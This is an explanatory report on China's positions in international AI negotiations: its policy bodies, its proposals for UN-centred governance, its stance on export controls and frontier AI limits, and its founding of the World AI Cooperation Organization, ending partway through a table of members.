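# China in international AI negotiations and its stance on limits to frontier AI

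## Who speaks for China on AI, and the basic terms

The United States leads the world in artificial intelligence, and China is second. Since 2022, the Chinese government has published formal proposals on how states should govern the technology, and it wants them to settle the rules mainly at the United Nations. Over the same years, a debate has also grown, most loudly in the United States, about whether to slow or cap the most advanced systems.

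On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, head of the US company Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower development of advanced AI and continued restrictions on the sale of top-end chips to China. Two days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development*. In talks from 20 to 23 September, Chinese and US trade negotiators agreed to set up an AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to a Chinese commerce ministry announcement reported in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

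The two decisions appear compatible. Amodei had tied the slowdown to measures meant to keep China behind, while the dialogue commits Beijing to talks and sets no limits on Chinese models. It remains unclear whether China objects to restraint itself or to the terms Americans have proposed, and whether a lasting role in setting the rules would change its answer.

### Basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models it covers change every few months. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people in almost every field of thought. The Trump administration, however, calls AI in general "Super Intelligence", or SI, which makes the term confusing. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reports that Washington named the September arrangement the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, while the Chinese commerce ministry calls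 it an AI dialogue. The American name could be misread to mean that the two governments had opened talks on superintelligence in particular.

Compute is the chips and computing time that developers use to train and run models. Export controls are US rules that restrict the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, or remote access to them, and they make compute scarcer in China. Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, which helps developers get around some of that scarcity. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation the next day in a statement translated in Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026).

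Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better successors with little human involvement. If this happened quickly, a lead of a few months might grow until no rival could catch up, which is much of the reason the argument over limits is urgent. Pacing, the mildest of the proposed limits, means developers deliberately slow the improvement of frontier models without stopping it.

### What binds a state and what does not

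Governments can make the same commitment on AI in several legal forms, and the form determines the consequences of breaking it.

A political declaration states what governments intend to do but creates no legal duty, and a government that ignores it risks only its reputation. One example is the declaration on responsible military use of AI that the United States launched in 2023, the subject of *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023).

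A UN General Assembly resolution carries the weight of a vote by nearly all states, but it is only a recommendation except on the UN's internal matters. It can still create institutions. Ma (2025), in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, praised the resolution that set up a UN scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. That resolution does not oblige states to follow the panel's findings or the dialogue's conclusions. The Security Council can make decisions that bind every UN member, and China can veto them as one of its five permanent members.

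A treaty becomes legally binding in stages. After negotiators settle the text, states sign it, which normally shows support and obliges them only to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. A state consents to the treaty's duties by ratifying it, usually after approval at home, which in China is decided by the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress and in the United States requires the agreement of two thirds of the senators voting. The treaty enters into force once it meets a condition set in its text, often a minimum number of ratifications, and then binds only the states that have ratified it. Some agreements instead bind on signature, without ratification. When 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a body based in Shanghai, on 16 July 2026, the legal effect of their signatures therefore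 depended on the agreement's terms on ratification and entry into force.

Bilateral understandings are harder to classify. Two governments can make an agreement under almost any title binding if they intend it to be, but they can also agree on something in conversation and announce it separately. Xi Jinping and Joe Biden did this in 2024 when they agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The September 2026 dialogue looks similar. The commerce ministry described it as a "consensus" among the results of a round of trade talks, a term used for political commitments, and either side could let it lapse without breaking a treaty.

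Countries can break even a binding agreement, so arms control treaties often include verification, the means by which each party checks that the others are complying. Verification is among the hardest parts of an AI agreement to design.

### Who makes the policy

Formal responsibility for AI is spread across the Chinese state, and much of what outsiders know about who does what comes from people who talk to the officials involved. The fullest public account is Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, written after the Trump-Xi summit of May 2026. He warns that the internal politics are hard to read from outside and that parts of it are informed speculation.

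The Communist Party holds the power. Its leaders direct ministries through reporting lines and Party committees inside the ministries, and they set policy in Party commissions that rank above the ministries. In September 2026, the state security minister quoted Xi's instruction to officials to "firmly retain the initiative in the development and governance of artificial intelligence". The instruction treats development and governance as parts of one aim, and no ministry is free to give up development for the sake of governance.

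The foreign ministry represents China in most AI discussions abroad. Wang Yi, the foreign minister, also sits on the Politburo and runs the office of the Party's foreign affairs commission, as VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026) notes, which gives him more authority than his ministerial title alone. Below him, the ministry's arms control department handles AI. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the department's functions include organising negotiations on international treaties and agreements in its field, which also covers nonproliferation and export control. The ministry's *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026), an account of an August 2026 conference in Xi'an attended by the UN, identifies the department's head, Sun Xiaobo, as the ministry's Coordinator for AI Affairs. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, presents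 its position on military AI at the UN; Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026) summarises one such speech. If states ever negotiate a treaty on frontier AI, China's negotiators will probably come from the arms control department, with habits formed in nuclear and chemical weapons diplomacy.

When China and the United States first met on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* lists the other Chinese participants as the ministries for science and for industry, the planning commission, the internet regulator and the office of the Party's foreign affairs commission. In 2026 economic officials took over the lead, and the new dialogue is part of the trade consultations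 that Vice Premier He Lifeng runs with US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Sheehan had picked He as Bessent's most logical counterpart, partly because the two already dealt with each other on trade.

He Lifeng's rise also favours his old employer, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planning agency. Sheehan reports that after the release of ChatGPT the leadership, alarmed by the gap with the United States, asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across ministries. Beijing has never announced that role, and Sheehan could not establish how it works. The NDRC does openly lead the "AI Plus" plan for spreading AI through the economy, so it has good reason to ask how much a proposed limit would slow growth.

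The commerce ministry handles export controls and technology disputes. It also announced the September dialogue and has issued the sharpest official replies on distillation. The ministry works on both export controls and the AI talks, which American officials have kept separate. The Business Times' *Bessent hails 'very successful' China talks on AI, trade* quotes the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, as saying that export controls were not on the agenda when the sides discussed AI.

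Two technology ministries take part in China's AI diplomacy. The Ministry of Science and Technology advises the leadership on where the science is heading, and one of its vice ministers represented China at the first AI safety summit, in Britain in 2023. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology works on industrial uses, standards and testing. Zhang Guoqing, the vice premier who oversees it, went to the Paris summit in 2025. Sheehan links the higher rank of China's representative in Paris partly to a change in the summit's emphasis and partly to the invitations, since Chinese leaders thought Britain's came at the last minute and France's came in good time.

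The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, writes and enforces most of the binding domestic rules on AI. Carnegie Endowment (2023) called it the clear bureaucratic leader in AI governance but doubted that it would keep the lead once regulation moved beyond online content. It has since widened its reach. In 2025 two bodies under it published a framework of AI risks that includes loss of human control, and one of them is now turning the framework into technical standards. The regulator therefore has much of the expertise that an agreement on testing models would need. But it has little experience dealing with foreign officials, and Sheehan expects it to run a working group at most.

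The Ministry of State Security, China's intelligence service, takes part in testing for cyber vulnerabilities. It is not on the published list for Geneva, but its minister, Chen Yixin, has written at length on AI as a danger to the state. Any scheme that let foreign inspectors near Chinese data centres would presumably have to satisfy the ministry, though no official document states this.

Advisory bodies have influence but no authority. Expert committees under the science ministry drafted ethics principles that later shaped the wording of China's main diplomatic text on AI, the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in Paris in 2025, brings together existing laboratories and institutes and is China's closest equivalent to other countries' AI safety institutes. Sheehan was told that it answers to the NDRC. It is unclear whether the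 association has any power beyond that of its members.

He sees the same problem throughout the system: the officials best placed to talk to Americans often lack power at home, while the powerful ones often lack the experience or the wish to talk to foreigners. A Chinese negotiator's promise is more credible when someone like He Lifeng or Wang Yi backs it.

### How to weigh Chinese sources

Statements from China on AI range from Xi's speeches to newspaper polemics. Foreign reports often attribute all of them to "Beijing", although they deserve very different weight.

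A speech by Xi sets the official position. On 17 July 2026 he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a call to make AI development and governance a global effort, as Ng and Chan (2026) reported in *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*. The foreign ministry summarised his "four observations" at its press conference the same day (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026*, 2026), and a month later Sun Xiaobo told an audience in Xi'an that the speech had "paramount guiding significance". Officials have to repeat such a text, so it is good evidence of what Chinese diplomats will say for the next year or two. It is poor evidence of what China would concede in a negotiation, because a speech of this kind doesn't require China to give anything up.

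Formal position papers are nearly as authoritative and usually more specific. *Artificial Intelligence Issues*, from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists seven documents from November 2022 to September 2025. In June 2026 the government added a white paper on global governance, which Wang Yi presented in person, according to *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body* (Zhao, 2026). Because the papers are dated and carefully worded, readers can compare them to see when a demand first appears or drops out. The papers give opening positions but seldom rank the demands.

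A signed article by a minister counts for a little less. Chen Yixin, the head of state security, published one on 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei's essay, in a magazine that the internet regulator manages. Its opening, translated in Cowhig's (2026) *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, treats innovation as the main driving force and security as the baseline. The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes*, carrying a Bloomberg report, notes that Chen did not mention the calls for a slowdown and that nothing suggests anyone coordinated the timing. The article may therefore not be China's answer to the Americans. It does show that Chen regards AI as a serious risk, though the risks he dwells on are mostly hostile propaganda, espionage and foreign control of technology.

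Spokespeople answer reporters' questions with prepared language. On 28 September a reporter asked foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun whether the dialogue with Washington marked a shift in China's stance, and whether it could provide a sufficient framework for global AI governance. Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026) reports his reply that the UN should be the main channel and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States. The reply shows that the ministry had not changed its public line, but not how much the dialogue matters to the leadership, which the reporter wanted to know. Such replies are even weaker evidence on disputed facts. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* observes that the commerce ministry, in its first response on distillation, denied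 that Chinese companies had distilled US models but also argued that the practice is widespread in both countries.

Foreign coverage overrates state-media editorials more often than any other source. On 13 September the Global Times, a tabloid under the Party's own newspaper, the People's Daily, called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* and ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026) repeated the phrase in India and Paraguay. The editorial shows what the Party is content to have said in its name and which grievances it wants foreigners to hear. It is not a decision of the government, whose negotiators met the Americans a week later. Repetition in other outlets adds little. For example, the critical article in the People's Daily, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial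 interests* (2026), is itself a Global Times piece.

Scholars at state-linked institutes can say things that officials cannot. In May 2026, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested that leaving chip exports to separate meetings might improve the atmosphere of the AI talks (AFP report carried by TAG24, *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). According to Greer, the September talks were handled that way. Sun may have known what officials were thinking, or he may simply have seen what was practical, and one accurate remark isn't enough to tell which. An adviser's idea is evidence of policy only once an official adopts it.

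Scientists are further from power, and their own views are the best evidence of what the expert community worries about. Sheehan describes how, in 2024, Chinese specialists concerned with safety pressed the government to create an AI safety institute. Their pressure moved the government, but ministries argued for months over who would own the institute and settled on the looser association instead. Joint statements by scientific bodies are more cautious and may not reflect any one researcher's private opinion. One example is the statement in Digital Watch's *China science groups release global AI governance initiative*, which its sponsors present as professional and neutral.

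The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so an official who calls for AI *anquan* may be thinking of models escaping human control, foreign spying or banned political speech. For this reason, Sheehan translates the name of the regulator's new working group as "AI Safety/Security". When China endorses "AI safety" in the English version of a statement, the list of risks that follows is a better guide to the meaning than the phrase itself.

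## What China asks for in global AI rules

Three documents contain most of what China wants from international rules on AI. The first is the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), which Xi Jinping announced at the Belt and Road Forum in October 2023. It makes eleven proposals, most of them broad principles. China sent it to the UN a few days later with the *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023), under agenda items that included sustainable development, biological weapons and cybercrime. The second document, the ministry's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), has thirteen points and more practical detail. The third is Xi's July 2026 speech in Shanghai, built around his "four observations".

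None of these texts is a draft treaty. Their clauses set out what states "should" or "need to" do, so the obligations described below are those states would take on if negotiators made the clauses binding.

### The UN as the main channel

In the Initiative, China supported talks "within the United Nations framework to establish an international institution to govern AI". By 2025 it was saying that states should "take the U.N. as the main channel". The Action Plan uses that phrase in a point about helping developing countries catch up and about the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation. Chinese diplomats soon applied it to AI governance as a whole, as Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu did at the Security Council in September 2025, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026)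 reports that Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, applied it to all "global technology governance" on 24 November 2026.

None of the three documents defines "main channel". The Initiative also calls for "consensus-based decision-making", and together the phrases suggest that rules meant for every state should be negotiated in talks that all of them can join. The United States and its allies would then have to bring their proposals to the UN, instead of agreeing on them in a smaller group and then inviting others to sign. Fu criticized that practice in December 2024, when he told the Security Council that a small number of countries should not decide how the world governs AI (China Daily's *China's ambassador urges equitable access to bridge North-South divide* (2024)).

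Small states would gain a seat they otherwise lack, and China would gain a forum in which Washington cannot choose the participants. But consensus also lets any one government block a rule, and the US government has said it would. On 23 September 2026 Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, told the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", as quoted in dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*.

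Calling the UN the "main channel" for AI governance leaves room for other channels. In his July 2026 speech, Xi spoke only of the UN's "important role" and celebrated the founding of WAICO in Shanghai (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026). This was probably not a retreat, since Fu and the foreign ministry's spokesperson both used "main channel" again in the following months. Wang Yi's remarks of 23 October are harder to reconcile with the principle. He proposed that China and the United States "jointly discuss globally-applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026), although his own ministry had said in June that AI "should not be owned by major countries" (quoted in Global Times, *AI should not be owned by major countries*, 2026). Wang may have meant that the two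 powers would draft rules for the UN to adopt, but he did not say so.

### An equal right to AI

According to the Initiative, every country should have "equal rights to develop and use AI", regardless of its size, power or "social system". "Social system" is an old diplomatic term for the difference between communist and capitalist states, so the clause rules out treating China differently because a Communist Party governs it. The foreign ministry replaced "social system" with "wealth" in five principles it issued in September 2025, which made the sentence more appealing to poor countries. The ministry also said every state was entitled to take part in decisions on AI and share in the results "on an equal footing" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs).

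Such a right might only forbid states from obstructing one another's AI development, which would count against US export controls and require little of China. Or it might require states with advanced AI to supply those without it, which would also burden China. The phrase about sharing results suggests the more demanding version, but the ministry did not say who would supply AI or how much.

In September 2026, Fu also told the Security Council that states may choose AI technologies, products and services according to their own needs and the market, and that nobody should force them to take sides (Yicai's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026)). Such a right would protect poorer governments' access to cheap models, and it would also protect the Chinese companies that sell them.

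In November Fu spoke of the "legitimate rights of all countries to use technology for peaceful purposes". The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty includes a similar right to peaceful nuclear energy, but it also requires states without nuclear weapons to agree not to build them and to accept inspections. China's AI documents include the right without any such obligations.

### Barriers and blocs

China's bluntest language in 2023 was about trade. It opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, and opposed disrupting supply chains through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". A year earlier, the United States had imposed its first broad controls on the sale of AI chips to China. If the two clauses were binding, together they would require the United States to lift those controls and stop it from rebuilding them with allies.

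The Action Plan is much milder. It calls on states to "reduce and remove technology barriers" and to allow the open flow of "non-sensitive technology resources". The word "non-sensitive" implies that a state may withhold some technology. American officials would reply that the best chips are sensitive, and the dispute would then be over who decides what counts as sensitive.

In 2026 Xi renewed the complaint in a new form, asking states to "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI". MGR Online's *สี จิ้นผิง" จับมือ 29 ประเทศตั้งองค์กรความร่วมมือ AI โลก* (2026), a Thai report, treats this as a response to US sanctions and export controls, and no other reading seems plausible. The sentence appears in his passage on safety, right after the call to keep AI under human control, so a government that endorsed the whole passage would also endorse China's case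 against the chip rules.

China's officials were still making this argument in November, when Washington tightened the rules again to stop smuggling and the renting of Nvidia-equipped data centres in third countries (AFP's *China's Xi calls for greater international cooperation on AI*). The same week, the foreign ministry objected to "small circles" after the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting the AI supply chain (etnet's *美與9國構建AI供應鏈安全框架* (2026)). The nine included India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, so the group extended beyond Western allies.

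### Sovereignty and each country's own rules

The Initiative's rules on sovereignty cover both companies and states. Companies must "strictly abide by" the laws of the countries where they offer AI products, and states must not use AI to manipulate opinion or to interfere in other countries' "internal affairs, social systems and social order".

The commercial part would bind Chinese exporters as much as American ones, and governments everywhere want foreign technology companies to obey local law. The political part is much broader because "social order" has no agreed meaning. A government that censors could apply the term to a foreign chatbot that answers questions about banned subjects. This would benefit China and any other state that controls what its citizens read.

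Later texts express the idea more gently. The Action Plan calls for respect for "national sovereignty and developmental differences". Xi left the word "sovereignty" out of his 2026 speech and spoke of protecting the diversity of civilisations and the uniqueness of national cultures. The same day, Chinese bodies published an AI ethics plan that encourages each country to govern AI in the way that suits it (CADE Project's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026)).

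American officials also appeal to sovereignty. According to CNews' *Китай попытался перехватить контроль над ИИ у США* (2026), Kratsios urged states to preserve theirs and not to hand responsibility to international organisations. For him, sovereignty is a reason to keep the UN out. China wants the UN to make rules but also wants each state to keep its own system, which works only if the UN's rules are loose.

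### Help for poorer countries, and open source

China's promises of help to developing countries have grown more specific every year. In 2023 it asked for these countries to have more "representation and voice" and to receive assistance. The Action Plan encourages "leading countries in AI" to build infrastructure, joint laboratories, data sets and training programmes with developing countries. In 2026 Xi promised 5,000 places in training courses and seminars over five years, cooperation centres with six regional organisations, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. The Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) describes a plan that China's planning agency and other departments issued the same day to widen access to data, computing power and open-source tools.

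These offers would not oblige other rich states to contribute anything. A binding version would require the most from the United States, because it has the most compute to share. China would have to contribute too, though it would gain customers and gratitude in return.

Open source is part of the same offer, and China has asked for it in all three documents. A developer that releases a model openly lets anyone download, run and change it. Chinese companies already release such models. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and with 2.8 trillion parameters it is the largest open-source model by that count, according to *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026). A duty to share would hurt companies that sell access to closed models, as the leading American developers do.

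Sharing also makes control harder, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied. The Action Plan addresses this briefly by requesting "technical safety guidelines for open-source communities". Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, sees pressure on Chinese companies to stop publishing their best models, both because training costs more each year, so they need revenue, and because stronger models do more harm in the wrong hands. She read Xi's speech as a sign that Beijing is not yet ready to give up open source.

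### Human control and the growing weight of safety

China was raising AI safety before 2026. In the Initiative, it proposed a testing system based on levels of risk and told developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". But the request came in the fifth of eleven proposals, and the pace was to be "gradual". Safety was point ten of thirteen in the 2025 Action Plan, which covers risk assessment, sharing information about threats and emergency response. The plan refers to "controllability" but doesn't mention human control.

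Xi moved safety up to the second of his four observations. He asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and also called for measures to "forestall loss of control". He wanted a global framework "at an early date", whereas the Initiative had recommended a gradual approach.

Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina, calls this Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. Xi had used the term at a Politburo study session in January, but about future technologies in general. Arcesati doubts that he means what AI safety researchers mean by it. In Chinese policy, "controllable" can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The word for "loss of control" fits a misbehaving AI system better, and Xi's distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks may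 show concern about flaws in the models themselves. Arcesati does not think either point is enough to conclude that the leadership worries about superintelligence.

Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, attributes the change to China's progress. When Chinese models were far behind, officials thought regulating applications was enough. Now that the models are near the frontier, China has to address other countries' fears if it wants to lead. She leaves open whether action will follow.

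Fu repeated the language about inherent and secondary risks at the Security Council in September, and Wang spoke of human control in October. Xi's address to Asia-Pacific leaders on 19 November, *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (Xi, 2026), had no such language in its passage on AI. Xi called AI an engine of growth and encouraged its "broad application". Speeches at economic summits tend to focus on growth, so the omission is weak evidence that China's position has changed, but it does suggest that Chinese leaders still raise safety with some audiences and not others.

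The safety measures Xi listed would require little change from China, because it is building them at home. Chen and Gu note that the State Council's guidelines for the "AI Plus" plan already call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

### What the documents leave out

A rule limiting frontier AI would need a threshold, such as an amount of compute or a dangerous ability, at which a developer must stop or ask permission. China has not proposed one. It refers to "risk levels" without defining them or saying who would assign a model to a level. As a result, a state could commit to keeping AI permanently under human control, and nobody could show that it had broken that commitment.

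The Action Plan does not propose inspections either. Its closest suggestion is "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment", through which one country might accept another's test results. This appears under aid to developing countries rather than in the point on safety. A proposal to make AI services traceable is aimed at misuse by customers and would not let one government check another's laboratories.

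The three texts also contain no penalty, no duty to report accidents to other states, and no body to hear complaints. Statements of principle are often this vague, and the United States has offered less at the UN, where it rejects global controls altogether. Still, Xi's speech gives figures for training places and weather systems but none for safety. Two of China's other demands, consensus and respect for sovereignty, would make these gaps harder to fill. Consensus gives every state a veto over a threshold, and a government can cite its sovereignty to refuse inspectors. Inspection would still be possible, since states sometimes consent to it in arms control.

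### Fair demands or Chinese interests

One reason to take China's demands at face value is that a few companies in a few countries build the most capable models, while the effects on jobs, security and public life reach everyone. Liu Bin, China's assistant foreign minister, argued in September 2026 that AI's benefits will not spread by themselves, and that a monopoly held by a few countries and companies would lead to conflict (Global Times' *China to work with all parties to ensure Al delivers sustainable value* (2026)).

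Governments with no stake in Chinese industry say much the same. The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026) reports that Therese Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the Security Council that developing countries should not merely receive standards that others have shaped, and that UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants them to have an equal voice. It also reports that Bangladesh's foreign minister, who presided over the General Assembly debate, counted 128 delegations that raised AI in 2026, up from five in 2022. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, points out that most countries have no frontier laboratory, so an offer to protect them from exclusion will matter to them whatever Washington thinks of it.

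This supports the clauses on the UN, representation and aid more than the rest. Wagner asked for a part in writing standards, which is very different from asking the United States to sell China its best chips. China was also only partly excluded from earlier rule-making, since Britain invited it to the first AI safety summit.

Sceptics argue that the clauses on barriers, sovereignty and open source each protect something Beijing already has or wants. They say the clause against "unilateral coercive measures" turns a dispute over China's access to chips into a rule for every country, and the ban on disturbing "social order" protects censorship. Schaefer thinks free Chinese models give Beijing a rare chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology, and she sees WAICO as a way to get developing countries to adopt it. Costigan takes the appeal to poorer countries seriously but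 doubts that China would put equality before its own politics. She gives the example of Taiwan, which is building a language model on local data to depend less on Chinese ones, a project Beijing is unlikely to welcome as a contribution to cultural diversity.

A demand can serve China's interests and still be fair, so a better test is whether China keeps to its principles when they work against its interests. Arcesati mentions press reports that Beijing may restrict foreign access to Chinese open-source models, perhaps out of concern for safety and perhaps to stop know-how from leaking. If Beijing did so on national security grounds, it would be using the same argument it rejects when Washington withholds chips.

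## How China seeks influence through the UN and its own AI organisation

Although China cannot make the United States accept the demands in its position papers, it can win support for some of them from developing countries, which build little frontier AI but hold most of the votes in the UN General Assembly.

China's method has four steps. It offers poorer countries training, models and infrastructure, then gathers the interested governments in groups where they get used to supporting the same wording. Next, it takes a text to the General Assembly, where each state has one vote whatever its size. Finally, it offers to host an institution that will continue the work. China has not always followed this order, since it won its first UN resolution on AI before it had formed a group around the subject.

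### How help becomes support

Diplomats call the first step capacity-building, which means helping a country acquire the people, equipment and institutions it needs to use AI. One example is the 5,000 training places Xi promised in July 2026. Wang Yi described WAICO in the same terms when he met Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, on the evening of the signing. According to the Hong Kong news site HK01, he said it would help the Global South benefit equally from AI and keep the world from splitting into AI haves and have-nots.

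Help of this kind can affect a government's choices in two ways. Officials who learned to use a Chinese model in a Chinese training course are likely to recommend what they know when their ministry buys a system. A government that expects more help also has a reason to avoid quarrelling with China, even if China never asks for a vote in return. Both effects are plausible but hard to measure, because many of these governments agreed with China about the UN long before anyone offered them AI training.

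In December 2024 China and Zambia launched a Group of Friends at the UN, an informal caucus of states interested in AI capacity-building. In September 2025 the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), a Eurasian political and security group that includes China and Russia, adopted a declaration on AI. Its leaders backed a core role for the UN and welcomed the Group of Friends and China's resolution on capacity-building. The text in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* lists the nine countries whose leaders issued it, and all nine have since signed the WAICO agreement. India also belongs to the SCO but is not on the list. Most of the nine are close to China on trade or security, so they might have signed without any help on AI.

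The largest group, the Group of 77, is a much older coalition of more than 130 developing countries that negotiates at the UN alongside China. Its members make up a clear majority of the General Assembly's 193 states, so when they agree on a text, the United States cannot block it there.

### What China gained at the UN

The General Assembly adopted China's capacity-building resolution on 1 July 2024 without a vote. More than 140 states, including the United States, co-sponsored it. The resolution encouraged richer countries to help poorer ones with skills, data and infrastructure. It covered only non-military AI and put no limits on what developers may build.

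One clause of the Chinese resolution called for a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment, which Chinese diplomats could use as an argument against export controls. The United States backed the resolution anyway and tightened its controls again that December, so it evidently did not think the clause obliged it to supply China with chips. The long list of co-sponsors is therefore weak evidence of Chinese influence, since states readily support a text that requires nothing of them. China had itself co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI in March 2024.

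A year later, on 26 August 2025, the assembly adopted a resolution creating an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts assess the technology's risks, opportunities and effects, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss policy. Xinhua reported that the panel would present its annual findings to the dialogue, in Geneva in 2026 and in New York in 2027. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI. The resolution allows no more than two panel members of the same nationality, so China and the United States can have at most two each.

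China supported this resolution, but Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations. According to Xinhua, Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, said that developing countries must participate fully in shaping AI governance and that the process must follow the principles of sovereignty, fairness and transparency. This closely matches China's own position papers. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, welcomed the new bodies as a way to pool knowledge and build skills, so the idea had support well beyond China's friends. European governments might have wanted a scientific panel even if China had never asked for one.

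The United States broke the consensus in February 2026, when the assembly voted on the panel's members. China voted with the majority of 117 states, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. American diplomats objected that the panel exceeded the UN's mandate. This vote helped China more than the unanimous ones because it put China on the same side as Europe and most developing countries, though this was mostly due to the US decision to object.

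None of these resolutions and bodies binds a developer. The Security Council has more power, and it took up AI on 23 September 2026. At that meeting, Fu Cong defended each state's freedom to choose its AI suppliers, and Michael Kratsios warned against a drift towards global governance. China and the United States each hold a veto, so the Council could bind frontier developers only if both agreed, and their speeches suggested no common ground. China still gained from the meeting, because ministers from countries such as the Democratic Republic of the Congo had come to ask for a larger say and heard China offer one, while the United States rejected the kind of institution that might provide it.

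### From proposal to signing

China has to share the lead with others at the UN, but it proposed WAICO, provides its headquarters and signed up its first members.

Premier Li Qiang announced China's proposal for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization on 26 July 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *Agreement on Establishment of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization was signed*, 2026). The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) says Beijing was responding to the Global South's call to close the divide in access to digital technology and AI. Xi Jinping raised the idea with Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea that November (Fudan University, *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*, 2026). Vladimir Putin backed it in talks with Xi in February 2026, according to the Russian news agency Interfax.

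Other governments began to commit in the summer. Tanjug's *Serbia becomes WAICO founding member* (2026) reports that Serbia's cabinet approved founding membership on 25 June and said it expected joint research and shared expertise. Kazakhstan's government published its papers on the agreement online for public comment until 15 July, the day before the ceremony, according to the Kazakh legal news site Zakon.kz.

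Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July. Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan sent deputy prime ministers, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, most through their ambassadors, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November there were 38 signatories, and China counts all of them as founding members.

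The first signing took place ten days short of a year after the proposal. Governments seldom finish a treaty that quickly when it would impose heavy obligations on them, so the speed suggests that the founders had few disagreements to settle.

### Who joined and who stayed out

*World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026), citing a Reuters report, lists the organisation's original members as Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries. With China, the total is 29. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (RCC, 2026), a notice from a communications body for the former Soviet region, names six members from that region. *Россия и Китай вместе с 25 странами создали всемирный альянс по ИИ* (News.ru, 2026) also names Algeria and South Africa as members.

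| Region | Founders on 16 July 2026 | Among them | Signed on 30–31 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 13 | China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Viet Nam |
| Africa | 10 | Algeria, South Africa | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Europe | 3 | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 3 | Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela | Dominica |

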